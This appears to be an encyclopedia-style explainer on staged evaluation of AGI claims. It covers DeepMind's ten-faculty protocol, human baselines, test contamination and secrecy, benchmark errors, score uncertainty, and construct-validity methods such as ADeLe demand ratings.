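# Staged evaluation of AGI claims: targeted tests, human baselines and cognitive profiles

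## What is a staged evaluation protocol, and what is it meant to settle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about how to define it and how to recognise it. A staged evaluation protocol is a procedure for checking the claim that a particular system is AGI. Testers score the system on separate abilities, give the same tests to people, and then work out where the system ranks among those people on each ability. Google DeepMind published such a protocol in March 2026.

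A staged evaluation protocol is meant to address a practical problem, which is that people can agree on a system's scores and still disagree on whether it is an AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, without naming a definition, test or threshold (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The same month, Google DeepMind was still calling AGI close (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026). Another benchmark result would probably not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides would first have had to agree on which abilities count, whose performance to compare the system with, and how much of that performance it has to match.

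### The three stages

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) begins with cognitive assessment, in which testers give the system a broad suite of tasks covering ten abilities, called cognitive faculties. Each task should be a targeted test, meaning that success depends mainly on one faculty, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should also be held out, meaning that neither the system nor its developers have seen the items or the answers. This guards against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data, which lets it score well by recall. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. Each faculty should be tested in several formats, because the quirks of one format can raise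 or lower scores.

The next stage is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. They should have the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. A score of 70% on a memory test means little without knowing whether people typically score 40% or 95%. The group a baseline is meant to represent is called its reference population. Burnell and colleagues propose adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested in a demographically representative sample.

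The last step is the cognitive profile. For each of the ten faculties, the testers calculate the system's percentile, which is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. They list the ten percentiles side by side and do not average them, because an average would hide a profile that is very high on some abilities and very low on others. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described this unevenness in February 2026 as "jagged intelligence", noting that models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad also get elementary questions wrong (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

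Testers put the whole system through these stages, including its harness, which is the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer this to testing the bare model because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and people will use them together anyway. They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, which is awkward because we would not normally say that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

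In March 2026 the protocol was still a plan, with no measurements yet. The paper contains three example profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and describes existing benchmarks as insufficient for filling in a real one. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of the ten faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind has since built more tests, including the 544 prompts introduced that November in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), but these target the reliability of language models, which is not one of the ten faculties.

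### The ten faculties

The list of faculties draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of the faculties are basic. Problem solving and social cognition are composites, because each needs several of the basic faculties at once.

| Faculty | What it covers | One component |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Understanding speech |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | Using tools |
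| Attention | Focusing on what matters in a scene, a task or a train of thought | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction | Picking up a skill by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to do a planned thing when its cue comes |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences | Deduction from premises |
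| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely one's answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Steering behaviour towards a goal | Planning |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains | Forming new scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Inferring what another person believes |

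The taxonomy describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Psychologists divide human memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms, but a machine may have nothing like that division, so Burnell and colleagues look only at how much a system can retain, for how long and how accurately. They also count a language model's reading as perception, even though the model receives text as numerical codes for chunks of characters and never sees a page. They expect an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

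They do not always follow this rule. In their entry on reasoning, they say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. This is a condition on how a system reaches its answer, so tallying correct answers cannot check it directly.

Testers also have to decide where one faculty ends and another begins. Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information during a task, is classed under executive functions because it draws on attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory. Learning and memory are hard to test separately. A system that gets a new fact wrong an hour after seeing it may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and then forgotten it. The profile therefore depends partly on which faculty the tester counts a failure against.

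The authors hypothesize that these ten faculties together cover what a general system needs. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any one of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still have to show empirically how each faculty relates to performance outside the test.

### Levels of AGI, the forerunner

DeepMind had already tried to tie AGI to human performance. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine existing definitions, including a popular one that describes AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They pointed out that this definition does not specify which tasks or which people. They also argued for defining AGI by capabilities rather than processes, so that a system need not be conscious, or think as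 people do, to qualify. The 2026 taxonomy keeps that principle, and Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

Their own proposal was a grid. One side is performance, with five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile (the fifth version of the paper renames this level "Exceptional")
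- Superhuman: better than every human

The other dimension, generality, has only two values, narrow and general. A general system has a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few things. The comparison group depends on the task, and for writing in English it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of September 2023 at Emerging AGI because they reached the Competent level on short essays and simple coding but not on most tasks.

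The paper explicitly did not propose a benchmark. It left open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. It put the required share very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objected to treating generality as either present or absent and proposed five grades instead.

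The 2026 protocol fills some of these gaps. It replaces "most cognitive tasks" with ten named faculties, and it uses a single specified sample instead of a comparison group that changes from task to task. This changes what "above the median" means. Outperforming half of all skilled programmers at programming is much harder than outperforming half of all adults with a secondary education, most of whom cannot program at all.

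### Position among people and mastery of a task

A percentile is a norm-referenced score, which gives someone's position relative to other people. A criterion-referenced score gives the level of a task that someone has mastered, regardless of how others did. For example, if a course has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, it admits the 100 best, so each applicant's admission depends on how the others did. If the number of places is unlimited, the course can admit everyone whose mark indicates that they can do the work.

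Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996), in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, use the same case to show that the two kinds of decision need different evidence. When places are scarce, test scores need only correlate substantially with later performance, and the cut-off need only admit the right number of students. When places are unlimited, someone must also examine the cut-off by considering how many admitted students go on to fail and how many rejected students would have succeeded.

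DeepMind's cognitive profile is norm-referenced throughout, meaning it scores a system by comparison with people. A system at the 99th percentile for multiplying ten-digit numbers without writing anything down could still be wrong most of the time, because nearly everyone is bad at it. On a task that almost everyone does perfectly, a couple of slips could put a very capable system near the bottom. Other conceptions of AGI set a fixed criterion. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires a single system to succeed at three or more of five set tasks. A profile cannot show whether a system meets such a criterion unless someone has also established what a system at a given percentile can do.

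### From a score to a claim of generality

To get from test results to "this system is an AGI", an evaluator has to make three inferences.

1. From a score to an ability. The system got these items right, therefore it has the ability after which the test is named. This needs evidence that the system had not met the items before, and evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.
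2. From an ability to a human comparison. The system has more of this ability than a certain percentage of people. This needs a suitable sample of people, equal conditions, and measurement invariance, the condition that the test measures the same ability on the same scale in both groups.
3. From separate comparisons to generality. The system stands high enough on each of the ten faculties, therefore it is generally intelligent. This needs evidence that the ten cover what matters, and an argument for where "high enough" lies.

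Writing an argument out in this way is the core of argument-based validation, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for educational tests. Interpreting a score always involves a series of linked inferences and assumptions, and the evaluator must state them and check the doubtful ones. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* summarises Kane's four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the person performs in the test setting at large, extrapolation extends it to the real world, and implications apply it to a decision. An AGI evaluation also compares people with a machine, and validating an ordinary school exam, which only people take, does not show that such a comparison is sound.

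Crooks, Kane and Cohen divide the process more finely, into a chain of eight links running from the administration of a test to its consequences. They argue that the weakest link limits the validity of the whole, so strengthening the others doesn't help unless the weakest improves too. Suppose a system gets 46 of 50 items right on a test of attention but, unknown to the testers, 30 of those items were in its training data. The testers give the test to 1,000 adults, flawlessly, and find that the system beats 90% of them. The human data are sound, but the 90% figure reflects a mixture of attention and recall. Testing 10,000 adults would narrow the margin of error without correcting the figure, which would then become one of the ten positions in the cognitive profile.

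A later stage can sometimes expose a fault in an earlier one. If nearly all of the adults miss an item that looks easy, its answer key may be wrong. If it is, the testers must go back, fix the item and score everyone again.

Crooks and colleagues also warn that evaluators are tempted to work on the links they can study with numbers and neglect those that call for judgement. That temptation seems real here, because recruiting more people and computing tighter percentiles is laborious but straightforward, whereas nobody has a formula for deciding whether a test of attention measures attention in a language model. They advise anyone designing an assessment to work backwards through the chain, starting from the decision the results should inform. For AGI, this would mean first saying what decision a verdict of "general" should inform, and only then choosing abilities, people and test items. Burnell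 and colleagues start from the abilities. They describe what different profiles would suggest about a system, but they do not name one that would make it an AGI.

Showing that a system is not an AGI looks easier than showing that it is one. Morris and colleagues observe that it takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Burnell and colleagues likewise hold that lagging behind people on a single faculty shows that a system falls short of human generality. This avoids the hardest part of the argument, which is showing that the ten faculties are enough. But it still requires inferring ability from scores, and a low score can mislead as badly as a high one. A pupil who cannot read the instructions on a mathematics test will look bad at mathematics, but might have solved every problem if someone had read the test aloud.

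## What does a high score on a held-out test show?

A score of 90% on a held-out test is evidence that the system would get roughly 90% of similar items right. It doesn't show what ability the items test or how well people would do on them. The estimate can also be wrong, because the system may have seen the items after all, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the system may have been lucky.

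### How contamination raises a score

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a test published there will probably end up in the training data, and discussions of the test may too. A forum post that explains how to solve a problem will help a model with that problem even if the post words it differently. Burnell and colleagues therefore worry about systems that have seen strategies for particular items, as well as those that have seen the solutions.

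Suppose a system can solve 60% of the problems it has never met, but 30% of the test items were in its training data and it recalls all of those answers. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, the same as a system that has seen none of the items and can solve 72% of them. Testers cannot tell from the scores which system is which. They would have to search the training data, which developers of leading models mostly keep private, or use items that cannot be in it.

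A system with web access can also look up answers during the test. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, present Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions created because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests. The team tried to exclude questions whose answers could easily be looked up. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, if a model answered a question correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one, a person examined the question, and the team removed it if the answer was easy to find. This screening could only catch answers that were already on the web. The team then published the exam's 2,500 questions, and anyone who discusses one online may make its answer searchable.

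### Grades of secrecy

How well a test resists contamination depends on who has had access to the items. For example, the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize organisation released in 2025, are divided into three sets by level of secrecy. Each task is a puzzle with a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sets as follows.

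| Set | Tasks | Who has had access | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | High: any developer can train on them |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The testers, and companies whose models they have tested | Some: the items have passed through commercial servers |
| Private evaluation | 120 | The testers | In theory none |

The semi-private grade exists because the leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the test items there. A developer can promise not to keep the items, but testers have no easy way to check. To keep a test fully private, testers need to run the system on machines they control.

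This complicates DeepMind's protocol, which tests whole systems rather than bare models. If testers reach a commercial system through the company's servers, a private test becomes semi-private after the first run. Testers could write new items for every round, which is expensive, or persuade the company to install its system somewhere secure.

Competitors can also learn from their scores without seeing any items. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries. If a team has 100 versions of a program, and each can solve a different 20% of such puzzles, the luckiest version will typically score about 29% on a test of 120 puzzles (calculated by assuming that the versions succeed independently). A team that keeps the best-scoring version is therefore partly selecting for luck. ARC Prize guards against this by using the semi-private tasks for intermediate scores and the private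 ones for the final ranking.

Testers can also use a private set to check the scores on a public one. Scale AI holds back some questions from Humanity's Last Exam to measure overfitting, which is when a system has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new cases. If a system does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. The testers have to establish separately that the two sets are equally difficult, since the private questions might be harder. Equal scores do not rule out an unfair amount of practice, because a system can have had it for both sets.

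### Practising for a secret test

Developers can prepare a system for a secret test by training it on thousands of similar tasks. Similarly, a student who has worked through ten years of past papers will probably do better on this year's exam than an equally able student who has never seen an exam paper. NVARC, for example, the team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition with 24% on the private set, relied heavily on synthetic data (computer-generated training examples).

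Chollet and colleagues think that practice has also raised the scores of commercial models. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by sending it the grids as arrays of digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

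The inference seems sound because nobody could work out the colour convention from the digits alone, so Gemini's training data must have included it. But the public tasks use the same colours, so Gemini could have learned the convention without training on any private tasks. If the public and private tasks are similar enough, training on the public ones improves performance on both, and comparing the two scores will not reveal the effect.

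Whether practice matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from a high score. If a system learned to solve ARC puzzles by practising, its score still shows that it can solve them. But the practice undermines the conclusion ARC Prize wanted to draw, that the system can work out a kind of rule nobody prepared it for.

A program may need few other abilities to score well, as two very small programs that cannot hold a conversation illustrate. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while leading chatbots have many billions. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It starts from scratch on each puzzle, so earlier puzzles cannot have contaminated it.

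ARC Prize responded by changing the type of task. ARC-AGI-3, planned for early 2026, was designed around interactive environments that a system has to explore. This change works until developers start training on similar environments. DeepMind's requirement to test each faculty in several formats should also help, since practice on one format will probably help less with the others.

### Errors in the test

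Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bounty programme for errors until March 2025 and removed the questions that outsiders had correctly flagged. Outsiders can't check the questions in a private test, so the testers must find every mistake themselves or give someone else access. This is one reason to want the independent audit that DeepMind's protocol includes.

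Two audits from 2026 suggest that the problem is large. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that human reviewers had already screened. A system writes a fix for a fault in real software, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set.

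OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix may pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

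OpenAI's audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so it was well placed to catch tests that were too strict but would mostly have missed tests that let wrong solutions through. OpenAI has a stake in the result, because its own models compete on the benchmark.

The other audit concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier, originally 50 problems, now has 43. Few people can check mathematics at this level, and even fewer have access to the problems. If the answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and the testers may mistake a fault in the test for a limit of the system.

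### Checking the results

An auditor also has to check the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These cases are a small minority of all pairs and may not be typical, but they give little reason to trust a score that nobody has repeated.

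Results can diverge without anyone having been careless or dishonest, because two organisations may have used different instructions, settings or tools. Readers often cannot find out whether they did. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries in their collection lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce the result.

Those details can change a score substantially. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro had a baseline score of 31% at $0.81 per task. With a harness from Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, it reached 54% at $31 per task. Both scores are legitimate, but they describe different systems. An auditor confirming a score needs the same model, harness and budget.

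### How much of a score is luck

Even with a perfect test and an honest report, the items are only a sample of those the testers could have written. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample of items to another. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

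A score of 90% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%. Halving the width would take four times as many items. By the same calculation, the winning score of 24% on ARC Prize's 120 private tasks has an interval of roughly 16% to 32%. The formula assumes that the items are unrelated. Four versions of one question provide less information than four separate questions, so a test with many near-duplicates is less precise than its length suggests.

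The system itself is another source of variation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at the same task can produce very different results, especially when the task has many steps. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a model each data-science prompt about 100 times under the same conditions and reports the distribution of outcomes, including how often the model finishes the task, gets it right and writes code that runs. The repeated runs revealed patterns of instability that a single run would have missed.

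Running a small test repeatedly does not make up for its size. If testers run the same 200 items 100 times, they will know the system's average score on those items very accurately, but they will know little more about how it would do on other items.

A high score on a held-out test also doesn't show how the system copes with small changes to the question. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares two measures of reliability. One requires a model to succeed on all of ten attempts at an identical prompt, and the other requires it to succeed on a set of prompts that differ slightly. The comparison indicates that the first measures stability against randomness in the model's output, while the second measures stability against small differences in what the user asks.

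### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Humanity's First Exam combines the two kinds of repetition. Kelly and colleagues at Google built its 544 prompts as 136 families of four closely related tasks. The tasks are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team tested 18 models on single questions without outside tools, so that the results would reflect the models, not their harnesses.

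The five best models look very different depending on what counts as success:

| Measure | What the model has to do | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Succeed on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | Solve a family at least once | 100% |
| family pass^4 | Succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models at the bottom solved nearly every family at least once, but they also failed at least once on most families.

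A model can have a high average and still show such a gap. Four prompts with four attempts each make 16 attempts. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 right with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. A second model that always fails the same 5% of families and never fails the others also averages 95%, but it gets a perfect result on 95% of families. A user could learn to avoid the families that the second model fails, whereas the first model might fail on any family.

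Real models may match neither case. The five best solved every family at least once, so no family was permanently out of reach, but their errors were not evenly spread. Across the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did on text and symbolic tasks.

The team kept a seed prompt for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would seem absurd to people. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and the same models would probably do better on a random selection of such tasks. Google wrote the exam and some of the models are its own, so this isn't an independent audit in the sense of DeepMind's protocol. About 20% of the prompts are public, so outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also train on them.

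Testers can estimate how often a system will succeed on new items of the same kind if they have private items, an audited answer key and enough repeated runs. They need a further argument to call the result a measure of perception. Another prompt in the exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. A system that gets this wrong may have misread the sign, miscounted the letters or lost track of the order.

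Scale AI says that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on closed-ended scientific questions, but cautions that it would not by itself suggest AGI. Even the narrower claim compares a model with people, so supporting it requires knowing how experts score on the same questions.

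## Does a targeted test measure the ability it is named after?

Almost every test requires several abilities, and its name only indicates which one the designers meant to measure. If a system fails the neon-sign question, for example, testers can type out the words and ask for just the third letters. A system that succeeds with typed words can count letters, so it probably misread the sign. If it also fails with typed words, its vision may not be the problem.

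When testers type out the words, they remove the demand on vision but may add a demand on spelling. Burnell and colleagues mention spelling as a known difficulty for language models, which receive text in chunks of characters.

### Isolating one ability

To isolate an ability, testers vary how much of it the test requires and keep every other demand low. To test memory, for example, they might tell the system where 5 invented people live and later ask where one of them lives, then repeat this with 20 people and with 80. The sentences stay simple, so if the score falls from 98% to 60%, the system may have reached the limit of what it can retain.

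But 80 sentences also take more reading than five. Testers can check whether this explains a lower score by repeating the test with the list in view next to the question. If the score falls just as far, the system was mostly having trouble finding the right sentence rather than remembering it. This check takes more care with a language model than with a person, because a chatbot's harness normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. In effect, the list stays in view until the testers start a new conversation, and then the model can succeed only if the harness has saved something from the old one.

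The format of the questions also affects the score. A system that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 70% on a multiple-choice test (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). Open questions remove most of the guessing, but they require the system to phrase an answer and the testers to judge it. Because both formats involve more than the ability being tested, DeepMind's protocol requires several formats. If a system does well in only one of them, its score probably reflects the format more than the ability.

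### A memory test passed by searching the web

Burnell and colleagues give an example of a test that stops measuring its target when the system has a tool. The test is meant to measure memory for historical events, but the system can search the internet. Suppose it answers 55 of 100 questions about obscure treaties without searching, and 97 with a search engine. The 97 is a real result, but most of the difference comes from choosing good queries and reading the pages they return. DeepMind's taxonomy puts tool use under generation and reading under perception.

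The testers could turn off the search engine to make it a memory test again, but then they would no longer be testing the whole system, which is what the protocol recommends. Giving the people in the human baseline the same search engine would make the comparison fairer, but they would also find most of the treaties, and the resulting percentile would rank the system on searching rather than memory.

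Testers could also use facts that the system can't find by searching the web. For example, they could tell it about an invented treaty on Monday and ask on Friday where the parties signed it. However, this only tests whether the system can store and retrieve new information, and the taxonomy also counts existing knowledge of the world as memory.

In the Monday test, the harness might save the treaty in a file and look it up on Friday. The file seems to count as memory because the taxonomy ignores mechanisms, but then it is unclear why the web doesn't count too. One possible reason is that Burnell and colleagues define memory as both storing and retrieving information, and a system that searches the web has only retrieved what someone else stored. They don't make this distinction themselves, and say only that testers have to think the problem through for each test.

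### Comparing tests with one another

If two tests measure the same ability, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Such a correlation is called convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence comes from tests of different abilities, whose scores should be less closely related.

Suppose 40 systems take two attention tests and a reasoning test. If the two attention tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with the reasoning test, there is some reason to think they measure attention. If all three correlations are 0.8, the attention tests may be measuring reasoning, or all three may be measuring something more general. The evidence is stronger if the two attention tests use different formats, since two multiple-choice tests could correlate because some systems are better at eliminating wrong options.

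With AI systems, scores on all the tests could well be highly correlated, because a newer and larger model is often better at most things than an older and smaller one. The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that the broad factors researchers extracted from language models' scores changed within a few months as new models were added. Extracting factors works well with people because samples of people are stable enough over time.

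Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to many benchmarks at once. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to assess how the field handles construct validity. They warn that a weak link between a task and the ability it supposedly measures, if unrecognised, can lead to scientific claims and policies that lack good evidence. They call for better practices and reporting standards, and provide a checklist for benchmark developers.

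A checklist can show that a benchmark's designers never argued that it measures the ability it is named after. Someone has to examine the test items to find out what it does measure.

### Rating what each item demands

Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), works as follows.

1. Write a rubric for each kind of demand. There are 18 rubrics: 11 for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five for branches of knowledge, and two for features that make an item harder without calling for more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the item makes no such demand, to 5 and above, and gives three example items for every level.
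2. Rate every item on every rubric. Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, do this, which produced 289,944 ratings.
3. Give the items to a system and plot its success rate against the level of one demand. At each level, leave out any item that makes a higher demand of another kind.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The system's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%.

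In a classic test of social understanding, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item might get a rating of level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The curve in the last step is a logistic function. If *a* is the system's ability, *d* the demand and *k* the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))), which equals one half when *d* = *a*. Zhou and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. If the steepness were 1, the model would get about 79% of items right at level 3 and 33% at level 5, so it can fail items below its ability level.

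Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the ability doesn't depend on how many hard items the test contains. Llama averaged 62% on the 3,785 items left for this curve. If the testers included each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, because nearly all of the test would be hard. But the success rate at level 5 would be the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change. The ability also doesn't depend on how other models did. It doesn't show how Llama ranks among people either, which would require finding out how many people succeed at each level.

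Step 3 removes items with a higher demand of another kind, but it keeps ties. If an item needs level-4 knowledge of chemistry and level-4 logic, it can count towards both curves, and a model that knows the chemistry but reasons badly will lose a point on each. A stricter rule would separate the abilities better but leave fewer items, and the current rule already discards about three quarters of the items for the natural-science curve.

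To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of items and worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o understand the rubrics similarly, but weaker evidence about what the items measure, because a machine might solve an item without the reasoning a person would need.

### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

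Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check each benchmark's sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark is sensitive if it has enough items at every level of the ability it is meant to measure, and specific if those items require little else. The researchers found that many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or the other.

TempReason tests reasoning about time, and TruthQuest consists of puzzles about who is lying. Each targets a single domain, but benchmarks like these often made their highest demands on other abilities as well, so we can't tell from a low score which ability was missing. Other benchmarks, including TimeQA and a set of questions from the GRE and GMAT (the admission tests for graduate and business schools), made uniformly low demands. They might show that a system has a minimum of some ability, but we can't use them to find its limit.

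Some targeted tests measure the abilities they are named after. Benchmarks on specialised subjects, such as ChemLLMBench for chemistry, required a lot of knowledge of the field.

Some of the difficulty came from neither ability nor knowledge. For instance, a designer can make an exercise harder by including ten easy additions and giving credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each one right 95% of the time will then get credit about 60% of the time, although the exercise requires no better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation, and their "volume" rubric is meant to detect it, based on the time a fully competent person would need. The other rubric of this type, "atypicality", rates how unlikely it is that the item has appeared before in textbooks, in tests or on the web. If a model does much worse on atypical items, it may have succeeded on the familiar ones by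 recall. Zhou and colleagues also estimate how hard each answer is to guess.

Most of the 18 demands had low or moderate correlations with one another across the items, so they are at least partly distinct. The two correlations above 0.8 linked one demand, which covers learning, forming concepts and abstraction, to metacognition and to logical reasoning. DeepMind's taxonomy treats learning, metacognition and reasoning as separate faculties, but a tester who assembled a test for each from these benchmarks would have trouble telling the three faculties apart.

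The models' own results are better evidence that the scales measure different abilities. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models from three families and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and modelling other minds improved in models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1. If the scales all measured the same thing, it would be hard to explain why some scores depend mainly on size and others on reasoning time.

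### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard for a model, they should predict which new items it will get right. A system with an ability of 2 in one dimension will probably fail an item that demands 4 in that dimension, however strong it is in other dimensions.

To make the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor takes an item's 18 demand levels and an estimate of how hard its answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the language model will succeed. They compared these assessors with others that used the item's text, including some that were language models fine-tuned for the task.

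On new items from familiar benchmarks, the ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best of these alternatives. The probabilities based on the ratings were considerably more accurate, meaning that items with a predicted 70% chance of success were solved closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and benchmarks that were not in the assessors' training data, the ratings did substantially better than the alternatives. Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks is harder, and it is closer to what an AGI evaluation needs, since nobody can test a system on every task that matters.

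The predictions support the ratings as a whole more than they support each scale. Zhou and colleagues expect volume, atypicality and guessability to account for a large part of the predictability, and none of these is an ability. An assessor could therefore predict well partly because long and unusual items are hard, even if the attention rubric, for example, measured something other than attention. Testing that rubric alone would require pairs of items that match in every other respect, to see whether the item with the higher attention rating is harder.

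### Faculties without good tests

Burnell and colleagues say that many useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. DeepMind's prize competition was meant to fill five gaps, and the ADeLe ratings provide independent evidence for one of them, the gap in social cognition. Most of the 20 benchmarks did not require modelling other minds at all. All of the items were text, and most were factual questions with one right answer, so they are poorly suited to testing how someone handles a conversation.

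The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly offered $10,000 to each of the top two entries for every faculty and $25,000 to each of the four best overall. The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site about software tools. It names GAUGE, by Eros GenAI, as one of the four overall winners. GAUGE measures whether a model recognises its own uncertainty.

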